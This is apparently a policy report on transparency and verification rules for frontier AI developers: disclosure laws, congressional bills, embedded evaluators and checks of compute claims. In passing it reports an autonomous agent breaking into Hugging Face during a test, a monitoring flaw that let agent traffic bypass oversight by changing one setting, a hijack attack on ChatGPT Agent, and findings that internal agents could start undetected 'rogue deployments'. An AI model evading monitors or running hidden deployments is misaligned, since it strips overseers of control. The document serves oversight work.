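California puts more weight on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, while New York gives developers 72 hours. The California office also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

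| Record | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | AI Office | No duty to report it |
| Energy use | AI Office, on request | No duty to report it |
| Results of danger tests | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public, in summary |
| Test logs | Samples to the AI Office from companies that signed the code | No duty to report them |
| Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services |

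A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still meet none of the nine compute indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The definition of an incident needs as much care as the compute threshold. The Kill Switch Act, for example, might well not have covered the breach that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

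### Redactions and secrecy

California lets a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

This rule makes it harder for developers to benefit from outsiders' doubt about whether a result exists. If a company removes a biology result, readers can see that there was one and wonder why the company removed it. The state's attorney general can later compare the company's explanation with the original. The rule's weakness is that the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret, and an embarrassing paragraph may contain enough technical detail to qualify.

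California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records law. EU officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so a developer that gives them its records keeps the legal protection it would lose by publishing them. The European Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. The public can learn from the list that a model probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, but not whether it used twice or 20 times that much. This is enough to judge whether a duty applies, but it is of very little use to researchers who want to follow trends in computation.

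### Checking the reports and punishing false ones

The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, its powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

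California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small compared with what a developer might lose by disclosing. In the earlier lawsuit example, a two-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing $1 billion had an expected cost of $20 million. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay California's fine. In the EU, the same developer could be fined $300 million if it had $10 billion in turnover, so it would disclose if it saw more than a 7% chance of paying that fine. Companies also worry about their reputation and their relationship with the regulator, so a small fine still has some effect.

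A daily fine avoids part of this problem. Penalties under the Kill Switch Act could reach $2 million a day, which would equal the $20 million after ten days.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's guide to the new laws. An audit's value depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only checks that a developer followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework promised very little. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

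Officials need enough staff to read what they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposal for compulsory testing would bind developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, could keep up with new models. The paper suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers.

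MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to new models and information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, or 60 with an extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but if the agency were overworked, the review would do little to constrain developers.

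### The American compute rule that ended

The United States briefly required companies to report compute. In October 2023, President Biden ordered them to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, ten times the peak speed of the hypothetical developer's 10,000 chips.

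The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to report every quarter, including on training they planned for the next six months. The department expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

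The proposed rule might not have applied to the hypothetical developer. Its definition of training covered both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but its threshold applied to a single training run. A company that treated the two phases as separate runs could have argued that neither reached 10^26.

Biden's order came closer than any other American measure to requiring a compute-use record, and it lasted less than 15 months. A developer that expects the next president to cancel a duty has a reason to delay building the systems needed to comply with it. A statute would largely remove that reason.

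### What the first year shows

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest account of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims.

California has been quicker to trust AI developers' disclosures than to verify them. According to the study, the state still needs stronger evaluators and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The study also leaves open basic questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. These questions were surprisingly still open a year after the law passed, although it had been in force for only ten months.

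The study is more a guide to carrying out the law than a detached audit of it. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and others have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, people who favour the law's approach have little reason to exaggerate its gaps.

In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Vague language protects a developer that is held to a standard it wrote itself, so SB 53 may gradually make frameworks less precise.

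It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has added to what companies already disclosed. Before the law took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI published risk results with the flagship models that the transparency index examined in 2025, but Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not. A fair test of the law would be whether those four now publish useful summaries.

Europe's record is harder for outsiders to judge because the AI Office holds most of the evidence. The Commission also spent the first year helping companies comply and could not fine them. Its first penalties, or a long absence of them, will be better evidence than the notifications have been.

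### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three broad proposals for frontier AI were before Congress, and none had passed. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July; under revision | Senate bill announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
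| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan; Jay Obernolte has not joined the revision | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each model first | Models must meet government standards |

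The FRONTIER Act is the closest to a disclosure law. As introduced, it set duties according to the developer's size, including model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. That might force developers to disclose how they divide their research compute, the part of the compute-use record they guard most closely.

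SAFE AI could also cover compute-use records in another way. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. Computation is one of the main inputs, and enforcing a limit on it would require detailed records. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers. But most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, by which time developers would have replaced their current models several times.

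The original FRONTIER bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but all three proposals now leave stronger state laws in place. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that differing rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied that states can try out different approaches for Congress to learn from. He also opposed an earlier plan to suspend state rules for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

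Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump prefers that the industry regulate itself and could veto a bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Developers will probably face state and European duties for some time before any federal one.

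### Objections to a duty

Cost is a weak objection to reporting compute, since developers already keep the records. The objection is stronger for tests and audits. The $5 million audit from the earlier example would take 1% of revenue from a company right at California's $500 million threshold, which is noticeable but hardly ruinous, and smaller companies avoid most of the duties. Differences between states' rules could add to the cost, although New York and Illinois have reduced those differences by following California.

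The harm a leak could do depends on the record. A stolen compute total would do its owner little harm, while a collection of logs showing how to get past several companies' safeguards would be valuable to criminals and rivals. The EU reduces the danger by leaving most documentation with the developer until an official asks for it. Inspectors could also read sensitive logs without taking copies. Both methods make it harder for an agency to compare companies, and making those comparisons is one of the best reasons to collect the records.

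Training compute is a poor measure of danger, as critics of compute thresholds say. The Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. A rival that matched the hypothetical model with half the computation would use 5.4×10^25 FLOP, so it would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6×10^24 in four years, below even the EU threshold.

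The main reply to critics of compute thresholds is that a developer knows how much computation it plans to use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Officials can therefore use a threshold to decide which models to examine first, as long as they don't treat computation below it as proof of safety. The power to designate models below the threshold matters more each year, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

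A duty might also discourage voluntary sharing, because a developer that has met its legal obligations can tell critics that it has done enough. This matters little for compute totals, which the leading developers already kept secret before the European duties began. The risk is more serious for evaluation data, because some companies publish long reports on their tests, and their lawyers could argue for shorter ones if the law required only summaries.

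A drafter could make it harder to withhold results by requiring developers to list every safety test they ran before release and explain any missing results. But this would give a developer that expects bad results another reason not to run a test. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art. SB 53 mostly leaves the choice of tests to the developer's own framework, so a developer can still avoid reporting some dangers by not testing for them.

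## Giving outsiders confidential access and checking the records

An inspector who reads a developer's logs without taking copies can report the findings and keep the rest secret. This can greatly reduce what the developer loses by sharing. In the reliability example, developers lost 30 points by publishing, and only those with scores above 60 published. Suppose most of that loss comes from revealing the methods and logs that outsiders would need to see before they believed a score. If a trusted evaluator checks these in private and announces only the score, the loss might fall to 5 points, and every developer with a score above 10 would take part. The evaluator also eases Arrow's problem, because people can learn what a record is worth without first getting a free copy.

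Anthropic gives much the same reason for admitting evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, so it offers evaluators deep access in return for evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has already worked this way. Anthropic let METR read an unredacted risk report for its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), and METR then published its opinion of the redactions.

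Confidential auditing suits compute totals well. An auditor can report the number, or only whether it exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and two competent auditors who follow the same counting rule should roughly agree. Conclusions about danger depend much more on judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If two evaluators can read the same logs and disagree, the public needs to see some of the evidence as well as the verdict.

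People also have to trust the evaluator. Suppose that half of all models are safe and an evaluator approves 90% of the safe ones. If it also approves 10% of the dangerous ones, an approved model has a 90% chance of being safe. If it approves 60% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because the developer pays the evaluator or edits its reports, the chance is only 60%. Readers cannot tell which case applies unless they know who pays the evaluator and what it may publish.

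An outside evaluator labeled a "third party" may not be independent. *FLARE-AI* (2026) separates testing by the developer itself (first-party), by a contractor (second-party) and by someone independent (third-party). By that definition, many outside evaluators are second parties. For example, Google DeepMind let its outside testers choose their methods, but it paid them and wrote the reports itself, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

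### Government testers

Taxpayers fund a government institute, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, recounts how the institute has been building a testing team since November 2023. The paper also lists what the institute asks developers for: their own test results, which it uses for calibration, and enough time to report back before release.

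In 2024 OpenAI offered the American institute, now called CAISI, early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US and UK governments' testers, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows what a developer can gain from such agreements. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws in it. CAISI's staff at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but when they combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

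OpenAI got expert help with a problem that would have embarrassed it later, and it could describe the episode in its own words. A developer gains less when the institute finds a dangerous ability that would be expensive to remove. Because the agreements are voluntary, the developer could offer less access next time.

The current American system is voluntary too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a process for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the process under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing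 Framework* reports. Secrecy about the testing rules is harder to defend than secrecy about a model's weaknesses, which encourages developers to take part. The government can describe the rules without revealing any developer's secrets, and outsiders need that description to judge how demanding the tests are.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet, but an embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One flaw the employee found was that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.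 An outsider testing the model over the internet would have had little chance of finding this.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to data about the relevant infrastructure.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that this arrangement does not require competitors to coordinate, so a developer can adopt it without the antitrust risk of a joint pause.

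By early December both companies had signed agreements, on different terms:

| Evaluator and host | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Its own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
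| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic also has a middle tier for evaluators that see less than METR but can publish without approval.

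Another restriction is that Apollo can use what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can use the most awkward evidence.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. OpenAI describes the agreements, which it signed on 16 November, as a first phase.

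METR has produced the most so far. It lists two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, from 20 October and 5 November, and a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that found several new weaknesses. Apollo's six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months, so its reports are unlikely before mid-March 2027.

The published plans cover how models behave and how well companies monitor them, but do not include an audit of compute totals. Anthropic has put some subjects off limits to METR, but compute is not one of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check promises to slow development, a check that would probably require compute-use records.

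Embedded evaluators can leak a developer's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which drew on 39 experts, matches each type of access to its security risks so that evaluators needn't get more access than their task requires. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and laptops also makes it harder for them to take data away.

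### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

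The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditor. CNA adds that they aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027 and will have minimum standards for their internal controls by then. OpenAI counts its November agreements towards the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a firm to examine one minor control. The accord also creates no legal duty, whereas Illinois will require annual audits by law from 2028.

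### Whether evaluators go easy on developers

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its work has a reason to report favorably. Suppose it values future access at 10 units, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access by 30 percentage points. The expected loss from a harsh report is then 3 units, and the evaluator will soften the report unless it values its reputation for honesty at more than that.

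*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, which attacks the whole practice, claims that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, whatever they say. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the more measured argument that companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears, because they hold the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly found that evaluators have a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess.

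For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them could veto the report, but any participant could have left without the public finding out, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR says that, because its work depends on good relationships with companies, it contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

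The report concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. In March 2026 METR also reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access in October, so unwelcome findings evidently didn't end the relationship.

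On this evidence, dependence on companies leads evaluators to leave things out more than it leads them to approve things they believe are unsafe. Omissions are harder for readers to notice, and the worst is probably failing to report that a company quit an assessment. An evaluator could fix that by naming every company that starts one.

Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can do without a developer's fee more easily than without a developer's access. By contrast, the consulting firm Accenture is paid directly by Anthropic for its evaluation work, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which argued that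 embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep full editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and refuse payment that depends on the result. They also consider rotating staff and making them wait before taking a job at a company they assessed. Both measures have drawbacks, because few people have the skills and a new evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. A shared fund that every developer paid into would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they assess, but they would still need those companies' permission unless they had a legal right of access.

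### What companies do with the findings

An honest report does little good if the developer ignores it. In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the largest study of whether developers act on evaluators' reports, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings.

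From these, they classed 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate to the risk, and explicitly linked to the finding. A new safeguard or a change to the model could count.

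The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little better. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154, the share they ignored would be 43%. Companies that fear lawsuits have a motive to keep quiet about fixes and to withhold poor test results. That fear has some basis. In the week OpenAI announced its four evaluators, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

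Even so, outsiders need to know whether a company fixed the problem, and the study shows that they usually can't find out. Evaluators could require a public response in their contracts. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, propose that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and name a senior employee to answer for the findings.

### Researchers without a contract

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and developers could never hire all the people with useful knowledge. But outside researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. A researcher who estimates a 5% chance of a $200,000 legal bill faces an expected cost of $10,000, often for unpaid work.

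Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarizes a proposal based on a review of seven leading developers' policies. The review found that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending people who report flaws. Under the proposed safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. American officials already recommend a similar promise for people who report ordinary security flaws.

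A criminal might claim to be a researcher, so a developer would want conditions, such as requiring researchers to report flaws privately first and leave other users' data alone. With such limits, the promise exposes a developer to little beyond embarrassment over the findings. Embedded evaluators can get equivalent protection in their contracts. Neither kind of safe harbour helps with compute-use records, because testing through an ordinary account cannot reveal how many chips a developer used.

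### What cloud providers can see

The company that owns the chips is often the best outside source on a developer's compute use. It could report that use to a regulator from its own bills and logs, so the regulator would not have to rely on the developer's word.

| Question | What one provider's records can show |
|---|---|
| How many chips did the developer rent, and for how long? | An exact answer, for that provider's chips |
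| How hard did the chips work? | A rough answer from power use, or a better one if the customer shares performance data |
| Were they training a model or serving users? | Sometimes, from patterns in power use and network traffic |
| Which model did they work on? | Usually nothing |
| How much did the developer use in total? | Nothing about other providers or the developer's own chips |

The third question has become harder to answer. Pre-training looks quite different from serving users because thousands of chips work in sync for weeks. Reinforcement learning, which took 71% of the hypothetical developer's chip time, looks much more like ordinary service because it consists largely of generating text.

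In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. It had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later, and the rule would not have covered American developers.

Providers have no strong reason to report voluntarily. They could lose a large customer by reporting, and several of them also compete with the developers they serve. Google trains its models on its own chips, so it would not be an independent source on its own compute use. A regulator could ask for less, such as a notice when a customer passes an agreed number of chip-hours. The provider would then reveal very little about customers below that number.

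### Cross-checking a compute claim

The hypothetical developer claims it trained its model with 1.08×10^26 FLOP. Its records show 10,000 chips running for 139 days of pre-training and 30,000 chips running for 116 days of reinforcement learning. An auditor multiplies chips by hours and gets about 117 million chip-hours, which should match the provider's bill.

Next the auditor checks electricity use. Suppose each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. Then 117 million chip-hours should take about 163 million kilowatt-hours. If the meter shows 210 million, the extra 47 million would be enough for 33 million more chip-hours, or another pre-training run of the same size. The developer may have used the extra electricity for experiments or to serve customers, but it would need to explain the difference.

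The last step compares chip-hours with operations. At full speed, 117 million chip-hours would produce 4.2×10^26 FLOP:

implied utilisation = 1.08×10^26 / 4.2×10^26 ≈ 26%

This utilisation is within the usual range of 20% to 60%. If the developer had claimed half as much computation, the implied utilisation would be 13%, and the auditor would be suspicious. But a claim of 9.9×10^25 FLOP implies about 24%, which looks normal, and puts the model just under California's threshold. The check therefore misses the small understatement that matters most. To catch it, the auditor needs the number of tokens in each phase, or performance logs from a random sample of hours.

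A missing run is harder to find. Suppose the developer does 20 million chip-hours of its reinforcement learning with a second provider and doesn't mention it. At 20% utilisation, that hides 1.4×10^25 FLOP and lowers the reported total to 9.4×10^25. The first provider's bill shows 97 million chip-hours and its meter shows about 135 million kilowatt-hours. The figures for chips, hours and energy are consistent with one another because they all leave out the same run.

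The developer could also keep the run with the first provider and call it an experiment. If it spends four to ten times as much chip time on research as on its final runs, as Denain and Wu's estimates suggest, 20 million chip-hours would be only 2% to 4% of its total chip time.

Financial auditors face the same problem with hidden debts, and they look for them outside the books they are given. A compute auditor could compare the developer's payments with its list of providers, since 20 million chip-hours at $2 each would cost $40 million. It could also ask every large provider to confirm what the developer rented, and inspect purchase records for chips the developer owns. These checks require access to the whole company's finances, not just the record of one model.

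### Proving a result without revealing the inputs

Sometimes a developer won't let an evaluator have a copy of its model, and the evaluator won't let the developer see its test items. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary systems has to protect the secrets of both. Software can provide some of this protection. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR used a tool that protected users' privacy to study how people use Claude, and Anthropic released the combined results. The researchers still had to trust Anthropic to run the tool properly.

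A secure computing environment reduces the need for that trust. The two sides first agree on a testing program. One side then sends its model and the other sends its test items, both encrypted. The processor decrypts them in a part of its memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, runs the test, and releases only the score. It then uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign an attestation, which is a statement of which program it ran.

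Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 models in a secure environment. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the benchmarks were much simpler than tests in which an agent acts freely on a computer network. In the same year, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer would have if it ran the test on its own premises, so a neutral data centre would be safer.

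Hardware could also help prove a compute total. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the developer's account of the run. The proposal was only a design, and it would need the cooperation of the chips' makers and owners.

Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted chips. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer convinces others that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues generated a proof for a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, 100 proofs would take about a day, which is tolerable for a short multiple-choice test but not for an agent that calls a much larger model thousands of times.

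Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Also in 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. The hypothetical model has 40,000 times as many. If its training took a million steps, the proofs would take more than 28 years even at 15 minutes per step, unless the developer produced many of them at once.

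Faster proofs would still cover only the calculations that a developer chose to submit. A developer could prove one good score and not disclose 26 worse versions, or prove the size of one training run and leave out another. If every chip kept a signed tally of its own work, an auditor could detect an omitted run from a missing tally, but only with a complete list of the developer's chips.
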